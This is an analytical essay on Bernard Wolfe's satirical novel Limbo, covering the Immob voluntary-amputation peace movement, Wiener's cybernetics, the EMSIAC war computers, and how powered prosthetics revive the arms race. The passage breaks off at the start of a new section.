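# The Immob movement in Bernard Wolfe's "Limbo": amputation as a failed technical fix for war

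## What is "Limbo", and what world does Immob arise in?

*Limbo* (1952) is a satirical science-fiction novel by the American writer Bernard Wolfe. Most of it takes place in 1990, eighteen years after a nuclear war that two computers directed. In what remains of the United States and the Soviet bloc, a peace movement called Immob (short for "immobilization") teaches that people without limbs cannot make war, and multitudes of young men have given up their arms and legs as a result. Most of these amputees then put on artificial limbs stronger than the ones they lost, and the two blocs start to compete over the limbs and the scarce metal used to make them. Wolfe's hero, a brain surgeon, discovers that the movement goes back to a joke he once wrote in a notebook. Immob is an extreme case of a technical fix, an attempt to cure a social or psychological problem with a device or procedure without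 changing how people think and choose.

*Limbo* draws on several parts of Wolfe's earlier life. He took a degree in psychology at Yale in 1935 and then wrote for Trotskyist journals. In 1937 he spent eight months in Mexico as secretary and bodyguard to Leon Trotsky, the exiled Russian revolutionary. According to a publisher's note, Gollancz's *Collection*, he worked as a military correspondent for science magazines during the Second World War. He later edited one of them, *Mechanix Illustrated*. In 1950 he entered psychoanalysis with Edmund Bergler, whose theory that people unconsciously seek out suffering supplies most of the novel's psychology.

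Wolfe first tried out some of the material in "Self Portrait", a long story about a cybernetics laboratory that the magazine *Galaxy* ran in November 1951. Random House published *Limbo* in New York in 1952. Secker and Warburg published it in Britain as *Limbo '90* in 1953, and Penguin kept that title for a cut edition in 1961. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Wolfe, Bernard* rates it as perhaps the best science-fiction novel of ideas of its decade, but the magazine reviewers Anthony Boucher and J. Francis McComas called it a "pretentious hodgepodge" in 1953. The literary scholar Mike Ryder admires the book, but suggests in *EMSIAC Wars* (2020) that critics may have passed over it because of its rampant misogyny, its length and its heavy use of outdated psychoanalytic theory.

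Wolfe closed the novel with an afterword, "Author's Notes and Warnings", which mainly warns readers against taking it for prophecy. In a passage quoted at length in Scott Laz's review *Bernard Wolfe's Limbo* (2012), he writes that anyone who paints a picture of a coming year is "only fancying up something in the present". Wolfe calls such writing "essentially satiric (today-centered)". He chose 1990 because he thought the implications of a year like 1950 would take decades to emerge, and he professes not to have "the slightest idea" about the real 1990. It is therefore fairer to fault *Limbo* for misreading 1950, or people, than for predicting a movement that nobody founded.

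The afterword also lists Wolfe's debts. In a 1985 introduction reprinted in BingeBooks' *Limbo*, the critic David Pringle picks out the mathematician Norbert Wiener, Max Weber, Dostoevsky, Freud and, to Pringle's surprise, the science-fiction writer A. E. van Vogt. Wolfe called the result a "grab bag". The Wiener book he lists is *Cybernetics*, and much of the novel is hard to follow without knowing roughly what that word meant around 1950.

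### Cybernetics

Wiener coined the name "cybernetics" in 1948, from the Greek for "steersman". documenta's *cybernetics or control and communication in the animal and machine*, a note on Wiener's book from the German art exhibition, quotes the definition of cybernetics as "the entire field of control and communication theory", covering both machines and animals. Wiener held that a ship's steering engine and a human arm work in the same way, and that one body of theory could describe both.

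Their common feature is feedback. In the second edition of *Cybernetics*, first published in 1948, Wiener (1961) explains it with the example of a person picking up a pencil. Hardly anyone knows which muscles this requires, and the person wills only to pick up the pencil, not to move each muscle in turn. The nervous system continuously receives information, through the eyes or the sense of where the limb is, about how far the hand still has to go. It uses this information to direct the next bit of movement, reducing the distance at each stage until the hand reaches the pencil.

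The size of the correction matters as much as its direction. If the hand is eight centimetres short of the pencil and each correction removes half of the remaining gap, the gap shrinks to four, then two, then one, and the hand arrives. If each correction is three times as large as the gap, the hand overshoots by sixteen centimetres, then by thirty-two in the other direction, and gets worse with every attempt. Ships' steering gear can fail like this, swinging the rudder from side to side. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any patients did the same. Rosenblueth immediately said yes, and told them that the condition was called purpose tremor and often went with injury to the cerebellum. The three took this as strong evidence that voluntary movement is a loop, running out from the nerves to the muscles and back in through the senses.

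An engineer who accepts that picture can consider replacing part of the loop with machinery. The narrator of "Self Portrait" defines cybernetics as the science of building machines that copy the organs of animals and improve on them. This definition is much narrower than Wiener's but also much more ambitious, and it is the one that matters for the artificial limbs in *Limbo*.

The theory also had military origins, which Wiener acknowledged. In 1940 he sent Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran American war research, a set of recommendations for computing machines. One was that the machine should make all its logical decisions itself, with no human intervention between the data going in and the results coming out. He then worked on anti-aircraft fire. An aeroplane moves at an appreciable fraction of the speed of the shell, so the gun has to be aimed at the plane's future position, predicted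 from its past course. Prediction was worth attempting partly because the pilot's choices are limited. Too sharp a turn will make him black out, and a frightened man in combat tends to repeat the manoeuvres he learned in training. Wiener remarked that in both projects he was designing a system to "usurp a specifically human function", calculation in the first case and forecasting in the second. Wolfe's war computers take over another human function, command.

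### The war of the two EMSIACs

In the novel's Third World War, each side has turned its forces over to a computer called EMSIAC. Ryder takes the name as a plain reference to ENIAC, the American military computer first shown to the public in 1946. Martine, the surgeon, traces EMSIAC back to ENIAC in his wartime diary. He writes that specialists in games taught ENIAC to play championship chess, then moved on to military strategy, which they had solved by the mid-1960s. Now one EMSIAC sends instructions by ticker tape to his unit at a base somewhere in the middle of Africa, while another, on the far side of the world, instructs the enemy. A similar image had already appeared on *Time* magazine's cover for 23 January 1950, which Ryder describes as showing a computer as a naval officer, reading ticker tape and giving commands.

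Martine's job in this war is to treat the wounded so that they can go back to fighting. He works beside another doctor, Helder, who does not understand irony. One of their patients is a badly injured bomber pilot who has killed an enormous number of people and whom Martine calls Babyface. On 19 October 1972, the day when, in his words, "my unrobotized side, said no", Martine steals a plane. When an order to return to base comes through on the plane's EMSIAC printer, he smashes the printer. He gets clear just before a bombing raid reaches the airfield, and would almost certainly have died had he obeyed. The diary stays behind with Helder and becomes the founding text of Immob.

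The desertion sets off a chain of events that ends the war. Each EMSIAC is only a chess player, able to handle any situation as long as its opponent has statistical preferences like its own. When one machine goes out of action, the other has no opponent, a situation its designers never provided for. "It was built to play a two-handed game, not solitaire," Wolfe writes. The surviving machine stops working, which brings the war to an end.

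Ryder argues that this premise, on which Wolfe has built the whole post-war world of *Limbo*, is false. War is not like chess, because no two armies are ever evenly matched. Armies also fight to win, and a side that has handed all its decisions to a computer is crippled when it loses that computer. The loss of one EMSIAC should therefore give the other side victory.

The first half of this is surely right, though Wolfe would probably have agreed, since men who mistake war for chess are among his targets. The second half is less decisive than it looks, because it assumes that the surviving machine can recognise a win, and Wolfe stipulates that it can't. A chess program can detect checkmate, but if the other player leaves the room, somebody else has to declare the result. In this war, the people who might have declared it are waiting by the ticker tape for orders. It is still hard to believe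 that they go on waiting and that no general on the undamaged side telephones anyone.

Ryder suggests that the flaw may be intentional. The general's failure to telephone may also be deliberate, since Wolfe spends few pages on how a computer would run a war and many on people who obey without question. The two machines also have oddly human weaknesses. Each keeps its whole mind in one place, and neither foresees its own destruction or tries to prevent it, almost as if it wanted to die. Ryder also wonders why nobody toppled the system at the start if one desertion could do it. His answer, so far as he gives one, is that the machines were too useful as somebody to blame. Martine reaches a similar view when he looks back at the people he has known, himself included. He sees them all as "little EMSIACs, little war-makers, little robot brains", whose small wars the big EMSIAC had merely pooled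 into a large one.

That reading fits the afterword, in which Wolfe insists that he is describing his own day. But Ryder offers it only as a possibility and cites no remark of Wolfe's to confirm it. The passage could also be the result of carelessness, since the plot needs a war that nobody wins. The stalled game leaves two ruined powers, each with its old rival still in place and a machine to blame for everything that happened, whereas a victory would have left one power and a conquered enemy.

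### Martine's eighteen years away

The survivors on the American side live in the Inland Strip, all that is left of the United States after the war obliterated both coasts. The remnant of the Soviet bloc is the East Union. Summaries of the novel differ on this geography and other details. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes the surviving American territory as part of California, which does not fit with the loss of the west coast that Laz reports. David Griffin's *Limbo by Bernard Wolfe* (2019) places the Strip in central North America, as its name suggests, but extends Martine's absence to twenty years. Some accounts move his island to the Pacific.

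The opening chapters, which BingeBooks reproduces, settle the last two points. The island lies in the Indian Ocean, with Madagascar and Africa beyond the horizon to the west and Sumatra far to the east, and no cartographer has ever mapped it. The old chief, Ubu, reckons he first saw Martine eighteen and a half years ago. That is a few months too many if Martine deserted in October 1972 and the year is now 1990, so Wolfe's dates don't quite agree, but they are much closer to eighteen years than to twenty.

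Those chapters also show what the war did to places far from either power. Ubu climbs a hill wearing a tennis cap from a shop in Johannesburg, a silk scarf from a shop in Durban and cricket shoes from a country club in Cape Town. He and Martine collected them on scavenging flights in Martine's plane. The African cities are ruined and deserted, though some shops still have goods on the shelves. Martine has also brought back penicillin and laboratory equipment. He fits motors to fishing boats and grinding stones, which worries Ubu because the young men now have spare time.

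The islanders, the Mandunji, descend from people who fled one aggressor after another, and they value calm above everything. They greet each other with open palms to show that they carry no weapons. Martine marries among them and has a son, Rambo. He earns his place as a surgeon by taking over Mandunga, the brain operation that the islanders perform on their aggressive neighbours, and he continues it despite his misgivings.

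Then strangers arrive, the first since Martine himself. They are athletes with artificial arms and legs who say they are on a "training cruise" for the Olympic Games. Their clothes bear a large M, and Griffin adds that they seem to be looking for metals. Soon afterwards Martine leaves his family and sets out for the country he deserted. Critics disagree about why. Ryder says he goes to avoid being exposed as a deserter, Griffin attributes the journey to curiosity, and Laz thinks Martine himself doesn't fully know. Laz's version seems the most likely, because fear of exposure might make a man leave the island but would be an odd reason to go to the Inland Strip.

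Martine reaches the country in 1990 and finds amputees forming a leisure class, in a society where, as Wolfe puts it, "a man with his own legs had no footing". He spends much of the middle third of the novel trying to work out how this came about, through observation, conversations, research and a conveniently timed course of lectures. He learns that Helder has become president. The M on the athletes' clothes stands for Martine, because people there believe he died in 1972 and honour him as the father of Immob.

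## How is cutting off limbs supposed to end war?

In the notebook he leaves behind with Helder, Martine imagines a conversation with Babyface, the maimed bomber pilot. Much of it is about amputation, which Martine has spent the war performing. People call a man who has lost an arm or a leg "clipped". Figureable's *Wolfe’s Limbo. On Amputation as a Path to Pacifism*, an essay from a game-design project, explains that a clipped man is a victim because he had no say in losing the limb. Martine starts to wonder what would change if the man had a say.

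Martine begins by comparing war, and mechanised life in general, to a steamroller that people build themselves and that then flattens them as if it had come from outside. He thinks they keep building it because part of them wants to be flattened. War therefore supplies something people want, but very badly, because it takes its victims by force and wounds men who would rather have gone home along with men who have a taste for suffering.

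In the passage that Laz quotes, Martine imagines a better kind of war, one "in which all the casualties volunteered for their wounds". He calls this "Marx corrected by Freud". Marx wanted each person to receive according to his need, and Martine would distribute suffering the same way, giving the most to those with the greatest need. Nobody would have to use a "sorehead word like clipped" any more, because a man who had chosen his loss would be a voluntary amputee, or vol-amp. Once the need for suffering was satisfied this way, war would have no purpose left. Martine thinks a few good slogans would be enough to sell the idea, and he makes some up.

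He likens this to *A Modest Proposal* (1729), in which Jonathan Swift recommends that the Irish poor sell their babies as food. Both men start from a cold premise and reason from it in a helpful tone. Swift did not believe his premise, that poor children were livestock, but Martine does believe that people want to suffer. Only the conclusion he draws from this belief is a joke, so his argument is much easier than Swift's to mistake for a programme.

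### Psychic masochism

The serious half comes from Bergler, Wolfe's psychoanalyst. Freud had already described people who keep pursuing humiliation and defeat, usually with no obvious sexual pleasure, and called this moral or psychic masochism. Bergler held that unconscious masochism was universal, and he called the routine by which people feed it "injustice collecting".

The psychiatrist Arnold Cooper (1993), in *Psychotherapeutic Approaches to Masochism*, describes the routine in three steps. First, a person unconsciously arranges to be disappointed or humiliated. Then he rages at whoever hurt him. The rage is meant to prove to his conscience that he never wanted the injury, so it seldom puts anything right and often leads to another defeat. When the rage runs out, he sinks into self-pity and tells himself that such things happen only to him. In one of Cooper's examples, a man tells his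 wife he doesn't know when he will be home, comes back early to find that she has gone out, and berates her when she returns half an hour later. She gets angry too, and he spends the evening brooding on his bad marriage.

Cooper traces the habit to early childhood. A child whose mother frustrates him may find his helplessness unbearable, so he tells himself that he made her do it and that he enjoys it. He can then feel powerful even when he is hurt.

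Martine sees the same pattern in the war, on a larger scale. People built a machine to command them, obeyed it, raged at it for the results, and ended up pitying themselves. He writes in the notebook that they had to invent EMSIAC "in order that man could go on feeling sorry for himself".

Ryder describes Bergler's theories as long discredited, along with the wider neo-Freudian school to which he assigns them. But Cooper, writing forty years after *Limbo*, found that the three steps still fitted patients with what psychiatrists were then calling self-defeating personality disorder, though a review that Cooper cites found too little research to settle whether the disorder belonged in the next edition of the American diagnostic manual. Cooper allows that everyone collects injustices now and then, but nothing in the clinical evidence connects this everyday behavior to nuclear war.

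Even if Bergler was right about everything, Martine's proposal has another problem, though not one that matters in a joke. The routine works only while the sufferer is unaware of his own part in it. A man who has signed up to lose his legs can hardly rage at somebody for taking them. Either he has to admit that he wanted the injury, which the routine exists to avoid, or the operation leaves him unsatisfied and he looks for an injury he can blame on someone else.

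### Helder's edition

Helder was a pacifist long before the war. Hayles (1999), in *How We Became Posthuman*, a study of cybernetics and literature, mentions his fiery speech at a college peace rally. After his colleague Martine deserts, Helder finds the notebook among Martine's belongings and mistakes its jokes for a plan. He publishes it with his own commentary, which Hayles calls "flat-footed". The war has left people ready for any doctrine that promises peace, and the movement that grows out of the book makes Helder president. Babyface, whose real name is Theo, recovers from his wounds and becomes one of the movement's apostles.

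One sentence from the notebook shows how Helder misreads Martine. Martine writes that EMSIAC has "robbed" man of his decision and "made" him a slave of his destiny. He puts both verbs in inverted commas because he thinks people gave their decisions away and then complained of theft. Helder, as Ryder points out, ignores the inverted commas. Read without them, the sentence means that a machine committed a crime against mankind. On Martine's version, people would have to stop obeying, as he did when he stole the plane, whereas on Helder's they have to recover what the machine took from them, and Immob offers amputation as the way to do it.

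Immob changes the meaning of the steamroller in the same way. In the notebook, the driver and the man being run over are the same person. Immob's emblem shows a man being run over by a steamroller, which its followers take to represent technology in the bad days before the movement. They speak of learning to "dodge the steamroller". Hayles adds that the emblem is a fair picture of Immob itself.

Ryder builds his main argument about the novel on this habit of blaming the machine. People designed the EMSIACs, and soldiers chose to carry out the machines' printed orders. Blaming the machines frees both groups of responsibility, but a mere tool can't be guilty, so people first have to credit the machine with a will of its own. Martine notices the same need in the operating theatre, where he lets Babyface, a wounded pilot, hate him because "at such a time a man needs some living thing to blame".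 He says he will be the pilot's "personal EMSIAC" for the moment.

Ryder explains the habit using René Girard, a French theorist of ritual, who argued that societies redirect onto a substitute victim the violence that would otherwise fall on their own members. This works only if the participants do not quite understand what they are doing. The comparison is good up to a point, but in Girard's account the substitute suffers the violence. Both EMSIACs are out of action before Immob begins, and the violence falls on the arms and legs of the people who blame them. It might be better to say that Immob has found a second scapegoat, the human hand, which people can still attack.

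Ryder also thinks modern drone warfare reverses the arrangement. Commanders keep a human operator "in the loop", but training and orders leave that operator little room to refuse what the system proposes. If something goes wrong, the operator can then be blamed instead of the machine.

"I can't entirely dodge the responsibility," Martine says. "After all, I did make the jokes." This seems about right. He never published the notebook and could not have foreseen Helder's commentary. But he had worked beside Helder and knew that irony was lost on him, so leaving the notebook in that room was dangerous.

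### Motive, capacity and a pun

Immob mixes two arguments for amputation. The first is that amputation removes a motive for war, because losing a limb satisfies people's wish to suffer, so they no longer need a war to satisfy it. The second, simpler argument is that amputation removes the ability to fight, since a man with no arms can't fire a rifle.

Changing men's motives and removing their capacity to fight would call for different policies. If the aim is to change motives, the patient has to consent, but the surgeon could remove almost anything whose loss hurts enough. Removing capacity requires taking the limbs, and consent doesn't matter. Compulsory amputation would then work better than voluntary amputation, because the first men to volunteer for a peace movement are unlikely to be the ones who start wars.

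Hayles finds precedents for the capacity argument in Napoleon and Wiener. Napoleon, as the French theorist Paul Virilio quotes him, equated the capacity for war with the capacity for movement, and Immob concludes that removing the second removes the first. Wiener explained so many disorders as failures in the control of movement that treating war as another seems a natural extension. But his remedy for a hand that overshoots a pencil would be a smaller correction, not amputation.

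The link between the two arguments is mostly a pun on "arms", which can mean limbs or weapons. Martine remarks in the notebook that one might even "make up a slogan about disarmament being impossible with arms around". Helder's movement takes the suggestion seriously, and Proietti (1998), in *The Cyborg, Cyberspace, and North American Science Fiction*, lists several of its slogans. "He Who Has Arms Is Armed" is a tautology if "arms" means weapons, but if it means limbs, the slogan accuses everybody who still has any. "Make Disarmament Last" has a certain grim logic, since governments can abandon a treaty but an amputated arm does not grow back. "Arms or the Man" changes one word of the phrase that opens Virgil's *Aeneid* in English, making it a choice between keeping one's limbs and being human.

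The slogan "No demobilization without immobilization" treats sending soldiers home as the same kind of thing as making them unable to move. Proietti hears an echo of "no taxation without representation" in it, which would make Immob a second founding of the United States. The neatest of the slogans may be "pacifism means passivity". The two nouns sound related, but "pacifism" goes back to the Latin for peace and "passivity" to the Latin for suffering. The slogan therefore sums up the motive argument, whether or not Wolfe had the Latin in mind.

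Even the movement's name is a pun. Immob officially stands for "International Mass for the Manumission of the Benign". Manumission means freeing a slave, from the Latin for releasing someone from the hand, and a "mass" can be a religious service or a crowd. This wordplay is not evidence that amputation prevents war. The pun on "arms" doesn't even work in Russian, which has different words for the limb and the weapon, yet Immob has swept the East Union as well.

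### Who may lose a limb

Immob honours sacrifice and measures it by the number of limbs a man has given up, from uni-amps, who have given up one, to quadro-amps, who have given up all four. Hayles observes that men with higher-status jobs have given up more limbs. Janitors have a single amputation, while executives on their way up have all four.

Women are not allowed to become vol-amps. They keep their arms and legs and look after the men who have none. Hayles says that the movement also leaves Black people with unmodified bodies, and Proietti points out a related joke in the novel, where NAACP stands for the National Association for the *Amputation*, rather than the Advancement, of Colored People. Presumably its members are campaigning for the right to become vol-amps. Wolfe is mocking his own country, where a new order could announce universal brotherhood and still keep the old colour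 bar.

These exclusions also seriously weaken the capacity argument. If limbs cause war, a government that wanted peace would start by operating on the people who still have them, but Immob excludes every woman in the country. The exclusions make sense only if amputation has become a privilege withheld from people of lower standing. By 1990 the men of the Inland Strip seem to want the operation at least partly for status.

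### Pro-pros and Anti-pros

The early vol-amps had nothing to do and grew restless, so the majority party approved artificial limbs, called pros. The Pro-pros, who accept these limbs, control the government. The Anti-pros consider the limbs a betrayal and go without them. Martine at first mistakes a group of Anti-pros for dolls, because they lie in baby carriages under blue blankets with only their heads showing. They preach from the carriages through microphones, and one of the preachers is Tom, the son Martine left behind when he deserted.

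The Anti-pros' position fits the plain meaning of Immob doctrine, which teaches that people with limbs make war, whereas the Pro-pros have put limbs back on. Griffin reports the Anti-pros' demand that society go "unarmed", and they are the only people in the novel who use the word consistently. They can also argue that the point of the operation was its permanence. It works like a drinker giving his car keys to the barman instead of promising to walk home, because nobody then has to trust his judgement at midnight.

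The Pro-pros reply that a man who cannot fight deserves no credit for not fighting. Without prosthetic limbs, one of them says in a speech that Figureable quotes, he is "all amp and no vol", and even his pacifism is not a choice. If he has limbs that he can snap on and off, they argue, he is choosing peace whenever he doesn't fight. The argument has some force, because most people do distinguish a gentle man from a paralysed one, and a peace that lasted only because nobody could fight would be hard to admire.

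The argument for detachable prosthetics is a little unfair to the Anti-pros. They chose once, on the day of the operation, and people usually count a promise as voluntary even when it can't be taken back. The argument is also inconsistent with the claim that amputation prevents war by removing the capacity to fight, since a man with detachable limbs can choose to leave them on.

The Pro-pros try to answer this last point by arguing that the brain can control an artificial hand but not a real one. "A real hand always wants to make a fist and slug somebody," one of them explains, and its owner can't stop it. If an artificial hand starts to close, he can yank it off. But a fist closes because the brain sends the order, so the same brain that wanted to hit somebody would have to decide to remove the hand. A quadro-amp would also have to use one artificial hand to pull off the other, and would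 then have no hand free to remove the one that remained.

Immob's grander claim is that the vol-amps have reversed the defeat of the EMSIAC years, when machines ran men, because men now wear machines and can take them off. Bukatman (1991), in *Postcards from the Posthuman Solar System*, quotes a lecture that Martine attends, in which the speaker announces the discovery of "the Hyphen between machine and man" and says man wins "because it's man who has the Hyphen and not the machine". Yet the same lecturer praises EMSIAC as a pure brain with no irrelevant arms and legs, and congratulates humanity on rebuilding itself "in the image of the robot". Bukatman takes this as surrender to the machine, and it is hard to read it any other way, since people who had beaten EMSIAC would not need to resemble it.

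Hayles raises a more practical objection to the claim that the pros are detachable. Taking off the artificial limbs leaves in place the sockets that surgeons have built into the stumps and the economy that has grown up around making the limbs. A Pro-pro who takes off his arms to prove he is free also needs somebody to feed him until he puts them back on.

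## How do artificial limbs bring back the arms race?

The government of the Inland Strip approved pros because idle vol-amps were restless. Limbs no better than the originals would have been enough to keep them busy, but the engineers built plastic, atomic-powered limbs that far outdo flesh. In a passage that Figureable quotes, a high jumper bends his knees slightly, shoots up two hundred feet without scissoring his legs, and lands on shock absorbers. The world high-jump record when Wolfe was writing was just under seven feet.

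Each stump has a permanent socket that can hold an artificial limb or any other device with the right fitting. Some of the athletes who land on Martine's island have flamethrowers in place of arms, and they burn any vegetation in their way. They can also fly with a pair of rotors attached to a lengthened right arm. When they stop, they pull the tools out of their stumps and put on the plastic arms that hang from their belts.

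Figureable raises the question of why men who could have taken any shape settled for the usual two arms and two legs. The tools on the island suggest that they keep the human shape mainly when they are off duty. Nobody has to invent a weapon at this stage, because a flamethrower becomes one when its owner points it at somebody.

### The leg in "Self Portrait"

In *Self Portrait*, Wolfe (1951) had already imagined where such a socket might come from. The story is the diary of Oliver Parks, a cyberneticist who arrives at a Princeton institute in October 1959 to run its artificial-limb laboratory. He would much rather work on MS, the institute's secret project to build a machine that can direct a war. His test subject is Kujack, a soldier who lost both legs to a land mine outside Pyongyang.

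Building each experimental leg directly into Kujack's muscles and nerves would have required painful surgery and a long wait for the tissue to heal each time. The laboratory in this story therefore gave him permanent metal and plastic sockets, so that the staff could snap in each new leg for testing.

Twenty-three artificial legs have failed by the time Parks takes over. The twenty-fourth hangs from the stump and quivers, as if it had the tremor that Wiener and Rosenblueth discussed. Parks fits the twenty-fifth and asks Kujack, a former college football player, to think of kicking a ball. Kujack sweats with the effort, but the big toe only wriggles a little and the knee buckles.

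Parks decides that the laboratory is attempting two jobs at once. The first, which he calls the K side, for "kinesthetic", is to reproduce the movement of a leg. He knows how to build this with motors and solenoids (coils that turn an electric current into a push or a pull). The second, the N side, for "neural", is to connect the leg to the nervous system so that the brain can work it and feel what it touches. That would require artificial nerve tissue, which he thinks could take decades or even centuries. On 2 November, without telling his boss, he splits the laboratory in two, keeps K for himself and leaves N to his assistant.

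Seventeen days later Kujack walks by pressing buttons in his jacket pocket. Parks has succeeded by leaving out most of the loop that Wiener described. The order to move goes from Kujack's brain to his fingers instead of to the leg, and since the leg has no feeling, he judges where it is mostly by looking. Even so, on 23 December he kicks a football ninety-three yards in front of the press, a world record, and the boss assures reporters that K matters much more than N to amputees.

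Parks's shortcut helps explain why the pros in *Limbo* are so strong. An engineer can always fit a bigger motor, and a record kick makes a good photograph. A sense of touch is very hard to build, and nobody can see it. Parks complains that computer designers have an easier job because they copy one function of the brain, while he has to replace a whole organ. Weapon designers also have an easier job, since a gun on the end of an arm needs to do much less than a hand.

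By 1990 in the novel, engineers have connected artificial limbs to the nerves, a problem Parks gave up on, but the connection doesn't work very well. Under stress or excitement the limbs can fly out of control and smash whatever is nearby, so women refuse to have sex with men who are wearing them. These failures weaken the Pro-pros' claim that a man can master an artificial hand better than a real one.

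The story also contains an early version of Martine's joke. Parks's colleague Len Ellsom, who works on MS, gets drunk with Kujack, and they propose that computers work out the casualties of a war in advance and that each country then call for volunteers to fill its quota. Kujack suggests that a volunteer might trade a left arm for free restaurant meals and a blonde every Saturday. Ellsom has already told Parks about another scheme, in which two hostile countries build war computers and then, on an agreed day, each drops all its atomic bombs on its own machine. Parks, whom Wolfe otherwise treats as a pompous careerist, asks what would stop one country from destroying one computer and one set of bombs while hiding others. Ellsom calls him a Boy Scout and passes out, but Parks's question is the right one, and it applies equally to Immob.

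### Columbium and the way back

Making pros takes columbium, the metal now called niobium. It was a real strategic material in Wolfe's day, because jet engine makers wanted it for heat-resistant alloys and the United States imported nearly all its supply. In the novel, there is not enough of it for both blocs. This shortage helps explain the "training cruise" to Martine's island. Griffin has the athletes searching for metal alloys, and flamethrowers and rotors are useful for prospecting.

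A shortage of columbium would matter less if the vol-amps could give up their pros. Hayles argues that the sockets and the new economy make the change irreversible, even though every limb detaches and the vol-amps are officially free to stop wearing them. In her view, Immob's founders permanently connected people to machines instead of achieving the lasting pacifism they wanted.

Hayles bases her argument on the difference between a hyphen and a circuit. A hyphen joins two opposites without changing either, and Hayles thinks both Martine and Wolfe picture man and machine this way. In a circuit, signals run both ways and a change to any part affects the rest, including the person. If man and machine form a circuit, a man who takes off his pros does not become the man he was before the operation, because he is now an amputee in a country organised for people with pros.

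The economic half of this argument seems stronger than the anatomical half. One man could leave his sockets empty permanently if others looked after him, but a whole class of men could not without bringing the country to a halt. Martine tours a factory where plastic legs move along conveyor belts among refrigerators, toasters and typewriters, and jokes that people now have legs "to genuflect before the machines that make legs". Unlike a soldier who hands in his rifle, a vol-amp who disarms by giving up his artificial limbs can no longer walk.

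Both governments must therefore avoid running short of columbium, and each has reason to fear the other's stocks. The East Union accuses the Inland Strip of trying to hoard the world's supply. The Strip could truthfully reply that its citizens need artificial legs, but a store of columbium looks the same whether the owner means to make legs or weapons.

### The moral equivalent of war

The Pro-pros meant to channel this rivalry into sport. Laz describes their revived Olympic Games as the "moral equivalent" of war, a phrase from the American philosopher and psychologist William James. In "The Moral Equivalent of War" (1910), James, himself a pacifist, warned other pacifists that they would never win by dwelling on war's horrors, because the horrors were part of the attraction. He thought war also taught courage, discipline and a readiness to put the common good first, which no nation could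 last without. He proposed drafting young men into an army "against Nature" for several years of hard and useful work in mines, on fishing boats in December, on roads and tunnels, or at the kitchen sink.

Wolfe's Games keep the human enemy, which James wanted to remove from war. Conscripts digging a tunnel have no opponent, whereas the losers in the Games can resent their defeat and come back four years later with better equipment. The Games also remove most of the hardship, which for James was the point. His conscripts would have come home tougher and with a fairer idea of how other people earned their living, but an athlete who can jump two hundred feet by bending his knees learns little from doing so. The engineers now make the effort, and they learn how to build stronger limbs.

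James also noticed that countries preparing to fight each other were, in a sense, already at war. He called battles "a sort of public verification of the mastery gained" in peacetime. The Games verify that mastery in front of a television audience, so by James's own account they are part of the war they are supposed to replace. Their failure is good evidence against sport as a substitute for war between states that are arming, but hardly any evidence against his scheme for digging tunnels.

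### The Games of 1990

The Inland Strip has the better technology and has won every Games so far. For weeks before the 1990 meeting, Vishinu, the leader of the East Union, hints at a growing split between the two countries. He announces that his people are tired of the Strip's smugness and will show that they are the superior cyberneticians, not second-rate colonials.

They win every event. The television commentator first asks what the result means, "cybernetically speaking", and nobody seems very interested in the athletes themselves. By custom, the winners confirm at the closing ceremony that they will share their technology with the losers. This sensible rule ought to stop either side from building up a lead, but the Strip's unbroken run of victories raises doubts about how much it ever shared.

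Vishinu breaks with the custom. He says the Games have proved that the East Union makes the best pros in the world. He then applies what he calls the logic of the Strip's imperialists: "if we have such fine know-how also we should have all the columbium". The Strip cannot reject this argument without giving up the idea that better engineers deserve more of the metal. The argument is bad whichever side uses it, because while skill at making legs may be a reason to have some columbium, other people's need for legs is a reason too.

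He signals the East Union's athletes without waiting for a reply. They unveil new artificial arms that end in guns and open fire on the stand where the Strip's officials are sitting. Martine watches on television from a mountain retreat.

Wolfe published *Limbo* in 1952, the year the Soviet Union first sent a team to the Olympics and three years after its first atomic test ended the American nuclear monopoly. The East Union's surprise victory reads like a mixture of the two events. *Imagining the Worst* (Seed, 2000), a survey of fiction about nuclear war, treats the novel as a picture of the Cold War in which better limbs allow the arms race to persist "in a new guise". Seed adds that the blocs went to war because each believed the other to be its complete opposite, although their organisations were almost identical. In 1990 the two sides still resemble each other, with the same doctrine,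 limbs and need for columbium.

Seed aptly titled a chapter on the novel *Embodying the Arms Race* (1999). In a summary of an earlier article, printed in Science Fiction Studies' *Article Abstracts* (1997), he calls Immob an exercise in self-mystification, since its followers try to remove aggression and end up with limbs vastly more powerful than the originals. This description suits the ordinary vol-amps, who seem to believe what they have been told, but it fits their leaders less well.

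### Helder's bombs

Vishinu follows the shooting with a limited bomb attack on the Inland Strip. Helder, the president who taught a nation that pacifism means passivity, strikes back immediately. Ryder notes that Helder has been stockpiling weapons too, and Griffin remarks that he must have planned his defences years before.

Helder had some justification for keeping weapons. He was right about Vishinu, and a president who suspects his neighbour of hiding guns would be reckless to keep none. But Vishinu could have said the same about him. Parks had seen in "Self Portrait" that a public sacrifice does not show what a country has kept back. Immob made the sacrifice as visible as possible, with thousands of limbless men in the streets, but their missing limbs could not show whether either country had hidden weapons.

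In the last war Martine defied EMSIAC by smashing a printer and flying away. This time he goes towards the centre of the fighting and demands to see Helder. To get in, he alludes to a crime that only the two of them know about. When they were roommates, Helder took a nurse named Rosemary to the peace rally where he gave his speech, and afterwards raped her in her apartment. She killed herself, and Martine gave Helder an alibi. Helder was already violent before he founded Immob, and Martine's alibi helped him keep his reputation as a pacifist.

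As the bombs fall, Helder confesses to hypocrisy and warmongering, and Martine concludes that "Helder had become EMSIAC". Ryder takes this to mean that Helder is as bad as the machines people blamed for the last war, or worse. "Worse" seems right, because EMSIAC could only do what its designers built it to do, whereas Helder spent years preparing for a war he told everyone he had made impossible.

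Theo then kills Helder for his crimes. Theo is an odd executioner, since he did far worse on EMSIAC's orders as the bomber pilot Babyface. Ryder's argument about scapegoats also applies to this killing. Helder is certainly guilty, but other people built and launched his weapons, and once he is dead they can blame him as they used to blame EMSIAC.

Martine's son Tom also dies in the fighting. Martine finds him lying in the street, cut by flying glass, and lifts the blanket to find that he has also been castrated. Martine shoots him. Hayles suspects that Martine is partly trying to destroy the fear of castration that Tom represents, but mercy is enough to explain the shooting. Tom had followed Immob more strictly than anyone in its government. He had no hands to hold a weapon, and he could not leave the street when the windows blew in.

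## Why does the novel say the fix must fail, and is its argument sound?

Hidden weapons and a shortage of columbium bring down Immob, but Martine has a deeper objection that would hold even if nobody had ever built an artificial limb. It comes from his years on the island, where he performed a different operation meant to stop people from fighting.

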